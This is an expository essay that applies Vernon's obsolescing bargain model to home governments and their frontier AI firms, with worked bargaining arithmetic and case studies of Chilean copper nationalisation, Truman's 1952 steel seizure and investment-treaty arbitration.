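# The obsolescing bargain model applied to home governments and their own AI firms

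## The obsolescing bargain model and what it predicts

The obsolescing bargain model is a theory in international business. It predicts that a foreign company's bargaining position with its host government, the government of the country where it operates, gets worse with time. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, set it out in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. A company that has not yet invested can go elsewhere, so the host offers it good terms. Once the company has put its money into a mine or a refinery, it can no longer leave cheaply, and the host can reopen the deal. Vernon's term for this is that the original bargain "obsolesces".

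Vernon was thinking mainly of companies that extract natural resources in developing countries. During the 1970s many governments there nationalised foreign-owned resource companies, and scholars used his model to explain why. The model did less well afterwards. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2005), in *From the obsolescing bargain to the political bargaining model*, reported that its results were much weaker for factories and for rich host countries, and that many of their colleagues thought it had outlived its usefulness.

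The model can still be extended easily to artificial intelligence. Frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, spend heavily on data centres and training before the revenue arrives, much as oil companies spend on wells. One might therefore expect governments to offer them favourable terms early and impose harsher ones later. But the leading frontier firms are American and Chinese, and the governments with the most power over them are their home governments, those of the countries where they are legally based and run their business. Vernon wrote about states dealing with foreign companies, whereas a state and its own company share a nationality, a court system and usually some enemies, any of which may change the terms of the bargain.

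### How the bargain turns

Before it invests, a multinational (a company with operations in several countries) can usually put its money elsewhere. It often also has skills the host lacks, such as getting copper out of difficult rock and knowing who will buy the metal. The host wants the project, so it offers concessions. For example, Mongolia passed a minerals law in 1997 that the United States Geological Survey described as the most liberal in the world at the time, and its first agreement with the miner Centerra Gold exempted the company from income tax for ten years, according to *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015).

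Once the company has built a mine, it cannot get its money back by leaving or selling. Scholars call such assets hostages. The host controls the land, the company has to keep operating to recover its investment, and both sides know it. Eden and colleagues describe other changes that work against the company. Officials become less satisfied with the deal over the years, especially if the project earns far more than forecast and the profit goes to a head office abroad. Local people also learn the trade and start their own firms, so the host needs the foreign company less.

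Sunk costs and a learning host are distinct causes, and Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal model them separately. For the learning host, they write P for the share of the resource's profit that leaves the country with the company, and R(P, D) for the total profit. The total rises with P, because a better-paid company explores and invests more, and it rises with D, the host's level of development. The host keeps (1 − P) × R(P, D). It does best at the P where

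R / (1 − P) = ∂R/∂P,

that is, where giving away a little more of the profit brings in just enough extra profit to pay for itself. As the country develops, this best P falls, since a more developed host has less need of the company's skills. So a host that signs at today's best P will want to change it later, even if metal prices never move.

Sunk costs undo the bargain faster, without the host having to learn anything. Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party must make an investment that has value only inside one relationship, and the other party can then renegotiate. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal conclude that in such a relationship the obsolescence of the first bargain is guaranteed. This follows from their premises, but the record of actual companies, discussed below, does not support it outside mining and oil. Their conclusion depends heavily on the premise that nobody can make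 the host keep its promise. Mining contracts often contain stability clauses that freeze the terms for 20 to 60 years. The parties can also put their contract under the law of New York or London, but no court in either city can impose a serious penalty on a sovereign state. Mongolia, despite its liberal law and long guarantees, introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006, and Zambia did the same two years later, both during a boom in resource prices.

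### What the model takes for granted

The company in the model is foreign. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) explains that a foreign firm has no automatic claim to the rights and privileges of domestic firms, and that its home government cannot protect it abroad as it could at home. It starts as an outsider and has to earn insider standing over years, through local partners and a local reputation. The firm, its shareholders and most of its senior staff also have no vote in the host country. A home company starts with most of what a foreign firm has to acquire.

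Some theorists deliberately left out home companies. Grosse and Behrman (1992), in *Theory in international business*, wrote their account of bargaining for firms that cross borders, and remark in a footnote that a government's disputes with its own businesses raise different issues. Another footnote explains why bargaining with a city or province resembles bargaining with a domestic firm. A local government cannot formally discriminate against foreigners or threaten to expropriate them, and the company can appeal to a higher level of government or enter the country through another locality. A national government bargaining with its own firm fits neither the cross-border pattern nor the local one. It is sovereign and could conceivably seize the firm, but the firm can go to the same courts as any other citizen.

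The model also assumes that the assets are on the host's soil, which gives the host power over those assets but not over the rest of the company. Chile could take an American company's Chilean mines, but it had no control over that company's other mines, its patents or its engineers in the United States. A home government has authority over the head office, so it can forbid the company to sell a product abroad or to sell itself to a foreign buyer.

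Lastly, the host wants revenue, or things close to it. According to Eden and colleagues, the developing countries of the 1960s and 1970s wanted investment, technology, jobs, local purchasing and a better balance of payments. Hosts and firms quarrelled mostly over money terms, which divide revenue or ownership. A home government may care as much about control terms, which settle who may use a product and for what purpose, where the firm may sell it, and when the firm may release it. Vernon's model covers disputes over money terms, such as a tax on a piece of software, much more fully than disputes over control terms, such as an army's demand for unrestricted use of that software.

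### Five predictions

For the purpose of checking it against cases, the model comes down to five predictions.

- Timing prediction: terms favour the firm before it invests and tighten afterwards. This is the core of Vernon's 1971 account.
- Technology prediction: a firm keeps its leverage while it has skills or technology the government cannot replace. This also goes back to Vernon, who held that firms recovered their early advantage when an industry's technology grew more intensive, as Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, notes; Kobrin's own example is offshore oil in deep water.
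- Alternatives prediction: the side with better alternatives wins, so the chance to go elsewhere protects a firm, and rival suppliers help the government. It comes from general bargaining theory, and Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, give it a formal treatment.
- Escalation prediction: demands climb from taxes and conditions to part-ownership and finally seizure. Eden and colleagues summarise Vernon's range as running from higher taxes to complete expropriation; the joint ventures that many hosts demanded supply the rung in between.
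- Allies prediction: outside supporters, such as another government, lenders or customers, raise the cost of squeezing the firm. The source is Theodore Moran's 1973 study of Chilean copper, in which a company with allies did far better out of nationalisation than one without.

These predictions need not all hold together. Those about timing and technology can conflict, since a firm that keeps producing things the government wants is, in a sense, always negotiating before its next investment. The escalation prediction adds an order of events, but a government could well squeeze a firm hard without following it. Part-ownership need not prevent hold-up either. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal rejected a jointly owned company as a remedy because the host can demand a larger shareholding once the firm has paid for the mine.

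### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A project yields 16 and costs 10. The firm could net 2 by investing in another country. The state gets nothing if the project does not go ahead.

To divide the gains, the example uses a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 and that Bhaumik and colleagues apply to multinationals. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if the deal breaks down. The deal that the rule picks maximises

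(X₁ − D₁) × (X₂ − D₂),

where X₁ and X₂ are what the firm and the state receive and D₁ and D₂ are their outside options. When the two sides are dividing money, this means that each gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left over.

Before the investment, the project is worth 16 − 10 = 6. The firm's outside option is 2, so the surplus is 4. The state and the firm split the surplus equally, so the state gets 2 and the firm nets 2 + 2 = 4.

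Now suppose the firm has spent the 10 and could recover only 3 by abandoning the site and selling what it can move. The state reopens the talks. The two sides now bargain over the full 16, because the 10 is spent whether or not they agree. The firm's outside option is 3, so the surplus is 13, and the state takes half of it, 6.5. The firm receives 3 + 6.5 = 9.5, which is 0.5 less than it spent. It still signs, because walking away would mean a loss of 7.

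A firm that expects this won't invest, which leaves both sides worse off. The state misses out on the 2 it could have had, which is why even governments that intend to demand more later sign stability agreements.

The same arithmetic illustrates the predictions about technology and alternatives. If the state could run the abandoned project well enough to earn 5 from it, its outside option would rise from 0 to 5, the surplus would fall to 8, and the state would take 5 + 4 = 9. A state that cannot run the project takes only 6.5, so the firm's know-how is worth 2.5 to the firm. The state also takes less when the firm's assets are more mobile. If the firm could recover 9 of its 10 by leaving, the surplus would be only 7 and the state could take no more than 3.5.

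### Replacing the host with a home government

Three changes make the foreign host more like a home government. Each change below starts from the position after the investment, where the state takes 6.5, and alters only one feature.

Begin with courts. A firm can sue its own government under domestic law before judges whom that government usually obeys. Say that courts restore the first deal 60% of the time. The state's expected take is then

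0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 3.8,

and the firm expects to net 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. That is slightly more than the 2 on offer elsewhere, so the firm invests after all. The threshold is about 56%; if the courts were any less dependable, the firm would stay out. The sum ignores legal fees and, more seriously, delay. A ruling that arrives three years late may restore a deal that no longer matters.

Home jurisdiction also weakens the firm's bargaining position. Suppose the state can block every sale elsewhere, so that the firm recovers nothing if it refuses the new terms. Its outside option drops from 3 to 0, the surplus becomes the whole 16, and the state takes 8, leaving the firm with a loss of 2. A foreign host seldom has this power over a multinational, but a home government with export controls or a veto over foreign takeovers may have much of it.

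The last change concerns what the state wants. A home firm's workers and many of its owners are citizens, and officials may see its success as the nation's. Bhaumik and colleagues describe a government's aims as a weighted mix of its citizens' welfare and the private benefits of its political elite, and a successful national company could count under either heading. Let b stand for the value the state puts on each unit the firm earns. If the state takes t, the firm keeps 16 − t, and the state's payoff is t + b(16 − t). If the talks fail, the firm keeps 3 and the state values that at 3b. The state's gain from a deal is therefore

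t + b(16 − t) − 3b = (1 − b)t + 13b,

and the firm's gain is 13 − t. Nash's rule picks the t that maximises the product of the two gains. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − b)(13 − t) = (1 − b)t + 13b, and hence

t = 13(1 − 2b) / (2(1 − b)).

With b = 0, this gives 6.5, the same as for a foreign host. With b = 0.25, it gives 13 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 4.3. At b = 0.5 the state takes nothing, and above that t is negative, which amounts to a subsidy. The state takes less as b rises because it already gains from the firm's earnings.

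| Situation | State takes | Firm nets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the investment | 2 | 4 |
| After the investment, foreign host | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Courts restore the first deal 60% of the time | 3.8 (expected) | 2.2 (expected) |
| State can block every sale elsewhere | 8 | −2 |
| State values a quarter of each unit the firm earns | about 4.3 | about 1.7 |

Two of the three changes reduce the pressure on the firm and one increases it, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether a home government will treat a firm better than a foreign one would. That depends on which feature dominates in a given country and dispute. The model still predicts that the state's take will rise after the investment, even when the state values the firm's profits. If the state gives the same weight of one quarter to whatever the firm earns elsewhere, a deal made before the investment would have given the state about 1.3,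 and its take still rises by 3 once the firm has invested.

The 4.3 applies only to money terms, because the t in the formula is a transfer, in which the state gains exactly what the firm loses. With control terms, the state's gain need not equal the firm's loss. Suppose a demand would cost the firm c in earnings and is worth v to the state. A state that values a quarter of the firm's earnings will want it whenever v is greater than c/4. If c is 4, the demand need only be worth more than 1 to officials, and many security demands would easily be worth that much. Where the firm objects on principle to a use of its product that would cost it no revenue, c is zero and the state's interest in the firm's profits offers no protection. If anything, a government that wants its national champion to prosper has a reason to go easy on taxes and use its leverage to gain control.

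### Tests with factories

Vernon's model began with extraction, and researchers soon wanted to know whether it held for manufacturing. Most judged who had won the bargain by the share of a subsidiary that the parent company kept. This seemed a fair measure because many developing countries pressed foreign companies to take local partners.

Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, adjusted ownership figures because no data covered everything the two sides negotiated. Some companies like having local partners anywhere, so they subtracted each firm's average ownership in Europe, where governments generally did not intervene. They used the average for all American subsidiaries in a country to account for that country's preferences. Ownership appeared to depend on the firm's level of technology, how far it set its products apart from others', how much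 of the subsidiary's output went to other parts of the company, the diversity of its products, and competition from other multinationals, but not on the size of the investment. Technology and competition are the factors in the technology and alternatives predictions, so the results were decent support for the idea of bargaining power. They did not establish whether that power declines over time.

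Kobrin took up that question with a larger sample. He started from 203 big American companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad, dropped the oil and mining firms, the conglomerates and the heavy exporters, and mailed surveys to the rest that had factories in developing countries. This gave him 563 subsidiaries in 49 countries. Many parents owned 100% of a subsidiary, the most possible, so he used a Tobit model, a kind of regression for data that run into a limit. Similarly, attendance at a sold-out stadium stops at capacity even if more people want tickets, so a method that ignores the limit will misjudge demand.

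Kobrin found that relative bargaining power explained outcomes in manufacturing, but he did not find the steady, built-in decline in the firm's position that had strong support in mining and oil. Power could shift to the host where technology was mature and the subsidiary had few links to the parent's worldwide production. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, the bargain would obsolesce very slowly, and the firm's power might even grow. His data therefore supported the model's prediction about technology and qualified its prediction about timing.

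Kobrin's evidence on decline is limited because it comes from comparing industries and countries, which is weaker than following the same bargains for twenty years. Brazil and Mexico also supplied a third of the observations, though his conclusions did not change when he added a control for each. According to Eden and colleagues, Vachani's study of nationalisations in India between 1973 and 1985, which did look at change over time, also found that technology protected firms in the long run. It found that large investments protected them too, whereas Fagre and Wells had seen no effect of size. All of Kobrin's companies were American. He argued that this would bias the results only if bargaining power varied systematically with nationality, and he could see no argument that it did. That may be right among foreign investors, but it can't be assumed when comparing foreign firms with a government's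 own, because whether nationality affects bargaining power is then the question in dispute.

Ownership is also a flawed measure of bargaining success. Kobrin cites a survey by Paul Beamish of companies that had entered joint ventures. In developing countries, 57% of them named government pressure as a reason. In developed countries only 17% did, and most needed the partner's skills. In a rich country, then, shared ownership is weak evidence of who won a dispute with the state. Ownership is a poor guide to control as well. Lecraw (1984), in *Bargaining Power, Ownership, and Profitability of Transnational Corporations in Developing Countries*, found that subsidiaries were more successful, from the parent's point of view, at high and low levels of ownership than in between. Success increased with control over the critical operating decisions. These studies measured financial terms, but Lecraw's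 parent companies seem to have cared at least as much about control.

One older case contradicts the model's timing prediction. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe studied foreign car makers in Mexico in the 1970s and found that the government was strongest at the moment of entry, because the companies badly wanted access to the Mexican market. Eden and Molot write that the car makers' power increased once they had suppliers, dealers and workers all over the country. Their factories were as immobile as mines, but more Mexicans had come to depend on them. A home company typically has that kind of support from the start, and may gain more as it grows.

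### Two revisions

By 2001 some scholars wanted to replace the model. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?*, argued that it had become obsolete because it covered only bargaining between one company and one host government. He proposed two tiers. In the upper tier, the governments of home and host countries negotiate general rules on foreign investment, either directly or through bodies such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. In the lower tier, an individual company negotiates with the host government within those rules. Investment treaties are the clearest example of upper-tier rules. By signing one, the host government accepts limits before any particular project is proposed, which leaves it less room to demand better terms later. Bhaumik and colleagues point out, however, that governments can renegotiate treaties too.

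Ramamurti adds the home government to the model, but as the company's ally. When a government bargains with its own firm, there is no foreign host, and so no upper tier of bargaining between governments. No other government has an agreement with Washington on how Washington treats American companies, and in the United States a treaty with another country protects that country's investors. A firm at odds with its home government might still persuade a foreign state to press its case, for instance through trade threats, but it would depend on that state's goodwill, whereas a multinational abroad can often invoke a rule.

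Eden and colleagues keep the core of the model but drop its assumption that the firm's bargaining power steadily declines. In their political bargaining model, firms and governments bargain repeatedly over many kinds of policy, often for a whole industry, and neither side is bound to lose. They keep three elements of the original model, the parties' goals, resources and constraints, but treat each more loosely. The parties' goals differ but need not conflict. The value of a resource depends on how much the other side wants it, and resources include political connections as well as patents. Laws, treaties, pressure groups and a party's own earlier contracts can keep it from using a strong bargaining position. The side that ends up closer to what it wanted does better, but both can win. The obsolescing bargain remains a useful but rare special case.

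Eden and Molot's study applies the approach to the Canadian car industry. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had dominated the industry since the 1920s, and the 1965 Auto Pact formalized their position. By the time Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built Canadian plants in the 1980s, the three American companies counted as insiders, although they were legally foreign. Across the nine policy decisions in the study, the government bargained with insiders and newcomers together, and a concession to one group unsettled its deal with the other. On this view, foreignness is a matter of degree, and a company can lose it over time.

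This theory is so flexible that it can accommodate almost any outcome after the fact, since goals may agree or conflict, power may rise or fall, and constraints may intervene at any point. It serves better as a list of things to look for than as a forecast. Vernon's original model can be proved wrong, which is an advantage when there are cases to check it against. In a 1998 book, Vernon also predicted that the harmony of the 1990s between multinationals and states would not last, and that home governments as well as hosts would start asking the companies in their midst, as Eden and colleagues put it, "What have you done for me lately?"

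## Seizures compared: American steel in 1952 and Chilean copper in 1971

On 8 April 1952 President Harry Truman took control of most of the steel mills in the United States, which belonged to American companies. In July 1971 Chile nationalised its largest copper mines, in which three American companies held large stakes. Steel mills and mines are both hard to move, so both sets of owners had sunk investments. The steel companies won their mills back in under two months, but the copper companies never recovered their stakes, and the two largest received no compensation until after a military coup removed the government that had taken the mines.

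Nationality explains some of this difference, but perhaps not most of it. Truman acted alone, whereas Chile's president had a unanimous congress behind him.

### Chile takes over its copper

Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran Chile's big copper mines. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards 2025) reports that taxes and fees from those mines made up more than 80% of the government's foreign currency revenue in the late 1950s. The quarrel began over the price of copper. In 1940 the Roosevelt administration fixed the US price at 12 cents a pound, and Chilean copper sold there for 11.5 cents until 1950, far below the London price. The low price reduced the companies' profits in Chile and therefore the tax they paid there, so Chile was losing revenue because of a decision by the companies' home government.

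Chile then tightened its terms for the copper companies over two decades, though not consistently. A 1955 law replaced a flat 65% tax on profits with a rate that started at 75% and fell to 50% for a company that doubled its output. The law was partly a new offer to companies that expanded, and output rose steadily afterwards.

Chile then moved to part-ownership, starting in 1967, when the government of Eduardo Frei bought 51% of El Teniente, Kennecott's mine. Kennecott continued to manage the mine and act as sales agent, and lent the joint venture $80 million to expand. Anaconda refused to sell that year, but in 1969 it gave up 51% of its two main mines, Chuquicamata and El Salvador, in return for bonds. The 1969 deal also gave Chile 91% of the mines' earnings from any price above 60 cents a pound. Copper had risen from 31 cents in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the left argued that Chile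 could have kept the whole windfall if it had nationalised the mines outright.

Chile's grievance was only partly about money, so a larger share of the profits would not have resolved it. Moran's *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975) traces Chile's policy to a reaction against *dependencia*, the sense that outsiders whom Chileans could not control were making the decisions that determined the country's fate.

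Salvador Allende, a socialist who had promised to nationalise the mines, became president in November 1970. His lawyers chose to amend the constitution because an amendment would automatically annul the contracts of the 1960s, which an ordinary law might not have done. Congress approved it unanimously in July 1971. The American companies, unlike Chilean owners, had no senators to protect them, and conservatives voted for the amendment after adding language that limited it to the large copper mines and excluded smaller mines, factories and farms.

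Chile thus moved from taxes to part-ownership to seizure, in line with the escalation prediction. Kennecott's joint venture, which had looked like a compromise, lasted four years.

### Compensation without payment

Allende had said that Chile would pay. But his lawyers distinguished between expropriating a particular asset, for which the state owed the market price, and nationalising a whole activity, for which it owed only "adequate" compensation, possibly nothing. The amendment started from book value, the cost of a mine in the company's accounts after depreciation, and let the president subtract "excessive profits" going back to 1955. Allende's advisers had counted annual profits above 10% of book value as excessive. He raised the threshold to 12%, hoping to placate the companies and the Nixon administration.

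The sum for Chuquicamata in October 1971, in millions of dollars, was

242.0 − 5.4 − 13.1 − 300.0 = −76.5.

Chile started from book value and deducted for mineral rights, equipment in disrepair and excess profits. By this calculation, Anaconda owed Chile $76.5 million for the mine that Chile had just taken, and Kennecott owed $310.4 million for El Teniente. Chile offered small sums for two newer mines, which had little or no past profit to deduct.

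Edwards found these calculations badly flawed. Kennecott's lawyers pointed out that the $410 million in excess profits charged to El Teniente was more than all the income the company had received from the mine since 1955, which they put at $253.3 million. The profit rates were far too high because staff at Codelco, the state copper company, kept dividing by an old book value. Kennecott and the government had agreed on a much higher value in 1967, when the state bought its 51%. Using the newer value reduces Kennecott's profit rate for 1969 from 205.5% to 77.5%. The amendment also allowed Chile to leave the 1967 revaluation out of the compensation.

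The 12% line also ignored the risk of seizure itself. Let r be the return an investor can earn in a country that never expropriates anyone, p the chance of expropriation elsewhere, and β the share of an investment's value that an expropriated owner gets back. An investor who cares only about average returns will want a return R in the risky country such that

(1 + R) × (1 − p(1 − β)) = 1 + r.

Edwards takes r as 11.6% (Kennecott's worldwide return), p as 10% and β as one half. His paper gives the answer as 22%, but the formula yields about 17.5%. By Codelco's figures, Anaconda earned an average of 20.2% in Chile and Kennecott 34.8%. The risk premium in the 17.5% figure would account for about two-thirds of Anaconda's profit above the 12% line but only a quarter of Kennecott's. These shares are only illustrative because the 10% chance is an assumption. A reliable promise of full compensation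 would make β equal to 1 and remove the premium.

Edwards then recalculated the compensation, still deducting excess profits but raising the threshold to 14%, restoring the 1967 revaluation and using better estimates of what the mines were worth. All three large mines then qualified for compensation, between $85 million and $182 million in total. The companies had nowhere in Chile to make this case at the time, because the special tribunal for complaints ruled in March 1972 that only the president could decide on excess profits. Anaconda had not used the tribunal, and Kennecott went to courts in New York and elsewhere.

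### Washington's response

The United States never disputed Chile's right to nationalise, but it insisted that compensation be "just, adequate, and prompt". It also had money at stake, because OPIC, a US government agency that insured investments abroad, had sold both companies cover against expropriation. The American ambassador told Allende in September 1971 that taxpayers would have to bear the loss. Two weeks later a memo to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned that Chile might also default on some $185 million it owed for its 51% stakes. OPIC insured about $85 million of that debt for Kennecott.

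But Washington's hostility to Allende was older than the dispute. Richard Nixon met the director of the CIA on 15 September 1970, eleven days after the election and ten months before the nationalisation, and they decided to try to keep Allende out of office. The US later spent $8 million supporting his opponents. A foreign firm's government can be a powerful ally, but the firm doesn't choose its objectives. Nixon's aims in Chile went well beyond copper, so it is difficult to say how much of the pressure was for the companies' benefit.

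The prediction about allies comes from the Chilean copper case. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, compared how Kennecott and Anaconda defended themselves. According to Eden and Molot's summary, Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had built none and got nothing.

The final settlements look quite different. Augusto Pinochet's military government, which overthrew Allende in September 1973, wanted good relations with the United States and settled with the companies in 1974. Anaconda received $253 million of the $325 million it claimed, or 78%. Kennecott received $68 million of $276 million, or 25%. Moran wrote before those settlements, and the figures may not be comparable, since a settlement for Kennecott's mine would not include whatever it recovered on its insured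 debts. The case supports a weaker form of the prediction. Allies did not stop the seizure, and according to Edwards, Allende's government paid neither company for its mines. The companies were paid by a later government that needed American goodwill.

### Truman takes over the steel mills

The steel seizure began with the failure of the companies and the United Steelworkers to agree on a new labour contract in late 1951. Two federal bodies failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a strike for the first minute of 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly all their weapons needed steel. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running.

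Truman's order, which FindLaw prints with the Supreme Court's opinions, was milder than the word "seizure" suggests. The company presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and the companies still handled their own money and could pay dividends. The government took the power to set pay and working conditions. The Chilean state wanted the mines themselves, while Truman wanted only to keep steel production going.

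The companies sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day, so the government stayed in control during the appeal. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 May and ruled for the companies on 2 June, by six votes to three according to Annenberg Classroom. The decision came 55 days after the seizure order, and that speed mattered because court protection is worth much less if it comes too late.

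In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to order such a seizure must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes did allow the president to seize property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called one of them too slow for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a power of seizure in labour disputes and had voted it down. Truman could lawfully have sought an order under the Taft–Hartley Act sending the strikers back to work for 80 days, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, but the act had become law over his veto and had a reputation for being anti-union. Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief may take over factories to supply an army, writing that this decision was "a job for the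 Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

Judges today rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them:

1. The president acts with Congress's authorisation, express or implied. Presidential power is then at its maximum, and anyone who challenges the action has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
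3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Truman's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the seizure, which ruled out Justice Jackson's first category, where the president acts with Congress's authorisation. Jackson ruled out the second, where Congress has been silent, because Congress had already legislated on when the government could take over a plant, and Truman had not followed its procedures. That left the third, where the president acts against the will of Congress, and Jackson concluded that the seizure was unconstitutional.

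The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, a railway union, argued on the steel companies' side, although the seizure was meant to help steelworkers. Justice William Douglas gave a reason why a union might do so when he wrote that Truman was using the power to raise wages, but another president might use it to prevent a wage increase or to curb trade unionists.

*Youngstown* limited the president's power to seize property, but not that of Congress. Black wrote that Congress could authorise the taking of private property for public use, and no justice doubted it. The Fifth Amendment would then protect the owner by requiring just compensation. Douglas reasoned that seizing a mill is a taking, so the government must pay for it. Because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can make the seizure lawful. An owner is thus protected by both the need for a vote in Congress and the right to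 compensation.

Anaconda had neither defence. Allende had the full support of his congress, the strongest position Jackson described, and the amendment also changed the rule on compensation. The United States would have to amend its Constitution to nationalise a company on the same terms. Comparing the two cases therefore does not isolate the effect of the owner's nationality. That would require a Chilean owner under the same amendment, and there were none among the large copper mines.

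### Protection by passport

A foreign company that cannot rely on the host's courts may be able to turn to international arbitration. Many pairs of countries have signed bilateral investment treaties, in which each promises to treat the other's investors fairly and often lets them bring complaints to arbitration. One of the main venues is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) in Washington. Its founding convention covers disputes between a member state and "a national of another Contracting State". Companies cannot use it against their own government, except for locally registered companies that both sides agree to treat as foreign. Some local owners therefore acquire a foreign nationality.

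Tokios Tokelės was a printing and publishing company in Vilnius. Ukrainians owned 99% of its shares, and it had a subsidiary in Ukraine. In January 2002 it published a book that flattered the opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko. The company said that from the following month Ukrainian officials carried out tax investigations, went to court to void its contracts, froze its subsidiary's assets and seized documents. The company claimed protection under the treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania. Ukraine objected that this amounted to letting Ukrainians sue their own government.

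In ICSID's *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine*, two of the three arbitrators let the case go ahead. The treaty defined a Lithuanian investor as any entity established in Lithuania under its laws, and they refused to consider who the company's shareholders were. They noted that other treaties contain a clause letting a state deny protection to such companies, and that Ukraine and Lithuania had left it out. They also considered that the founders had set up Tokios Tokelės six years before the treaty took effect, so they could not have done it to get access to arbitration. The presiding arbitrator, Prosper Weil, dissented, warning that an unwarranted extension of arbitration would encroach on the domestic courts and on diplomatic protection. The company's subsidiary was also a claimant at first, but it had to withdraw because it was Ukrainian.

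Phoenix Action tried something similar and failed. According to an ICSID order in the case, Vladimir Beno registered the company in Israel in October 2001 as its sole owner, and in December 2002 it bought two Czech companies. Both were already in legal disputes by then, the Kluwer Arbitration Blog notes, and the Czech Republic argued that Phoenix was a sham that a Czech national had created to gain access to ICSID. In April 2009 the tribunal refused to hear the claim. It found that the purchase was only a pretext for using the treaty between Israel and the Czech Republic (Vis-Dunbar, 2009, *Tribunal disqualifies "abusive" claim by Phoenix Action against the Czech Republic*) and ordered Phoenix to pay the whole cost of the case, including the Czech government's legal fees.

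The cases suggest that a foreign identity helps if the owner acquired it before the trouble started and the treaty is loosely worded. American treaties tend to be tighter. The one with Argentina lets each country refuse protection to a company from the other if the refusing country's own nationals control the company and the company does no substantial business in the other country. Washington could therefore refuse protection to an American firm that sued it through a shell company in Buenos Aires. The Loewen Group, a Canadian company that brought a claim against the United States, lost its protection partway through the case. It went bankrupt, an American business emerged from the bankruptcy, and that business held the claim through a new Canadian company. The tribunal decided that the claim had become American and dismissed it.

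### Do governments favour their own firms?

The legal cases depend on particular treaties, and they don't show how governments usually behave. The broadest evidence on broken contracts comes from *The Shield of Nationality* (2015), by the political scientist Rachel Wellhausen. She reports that governments in some 110 countries nationalised at least 150 investments between 1990 and 2013, and that foreign investors publicly sued governments well over 550 times. She counts an act as a breach if the investor regards it as expropriation, whether or not a court agreed.

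Some of her examples are clear cases of favouritism. In May 2009 a fire at a Russian-owned casino in Ukraine killed nine people, and the government closed every gambling business in the country. A day later almost half the casinos were open again, including the Russian company's other branches. An Estonian company, Olympic Entertainment Group, kept its 24 casinos shut for 27 days, then sold up and estimated its losses at about $28 million. Russian and Ukrainian firms tended to win the gaming licences, and observers suspected that the selective enforcement was part of the competition for them. Olympic could have sued under Ukraine's treaty with Estonia, but a law firm failed to persuade it to.

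Wellhausen's main finding is that when a government breaks a contract with a firm, other firms from the same country tend to treat it as a warning and hold back investment, leave, or get their diplomats involved. Firms from elsewhere mostly do nothing, as *Investor–State Disputes* (Wellhausen 2015) also argues. A government with investors from many countries therefore risks less by mistreating one group. A later chapter of *The Shield of Nationality* argues that Ukraine's government became more likely to break contracts because its foreign investors had become more varied. This is good evidence for the alternatives prediction, at least among poorer countries dealing with foreign firms.

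It provides much less evidence about how a government treats its own firms, because every company in the data is foreign. Without domestic companies for comparison, it is unclear whether the Estonian casino owner's experience was normal for a business without friends in government. The mechanism might also be weaker at home. When a government breaks a promise to a domestic company, other domestic companies have just as much reason to worry, but their assets and customers are already in the country, and they have no embassy to ask for help.

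The Canadian car industry comes a little closer, because its established American companies already counted as insiders. Eden and Molot were partly wrong to expect worse terms for newcomers. Honda and Toyota at first got nearly the same tariff treatment, through agreements that Ottawa kept quiet. The United States complained on behalf of its own companies, and in the free trade agreement of the late 1980s Canada agreed to shut nearly all newcomers out of the Auto Pact. But when American customs officials tried to put a 2.5% tariff on Canadian-built Honda Civics, the Canadian government took Honda's side. The company had delivered the factories and jobs it promised, and officials now counted it as one of their own.

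Japan and the European Union later challenged the Auto Pact at the World Trade Organization and won. Canada responded by scrapping the pact in 2001 and charging everyone a 6.1% duty, rather than letting everyone import cars duty-free. This suited the American companies, since the Asian ones accounted for 90% of imported vehicles. Eden and Molot conclude that when two home governments take sides, the firms backed by the stronger one do better. They expect local firms, as "insiders par excellence", to do best, but this can't be tested here because American companies had bought up Canada's own car makers early in the twentieth century.

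The evidence that governments favour their own firms is therefore mostly indirect. The Chilean senators who protected local owners and the Ukrainian casinos make it seem plausible, but neither the study of broken contracts nor the study of car makers compares domestic and foreign companies in the same dispute.

### Where domestic protection stops

A domestic owner has much stronger protection against the government taking its property than against regulation. Black wrote in *Youngstown* that Congress could regulate relations between employers and workers and fix wages in certain fields, and it would owe the steel companies nothing for doing so. American courts treat a regulation as a taking only in fairly extreme cases. If a plant is worth 100 and a new rule about who may buy its products cuts that to 60, the government can usually impose the rule without paying anything, but it would have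 to pay 100 to buy the plant. A government that wants control of a company's product therefore has an obvious reason to prefer the rule.

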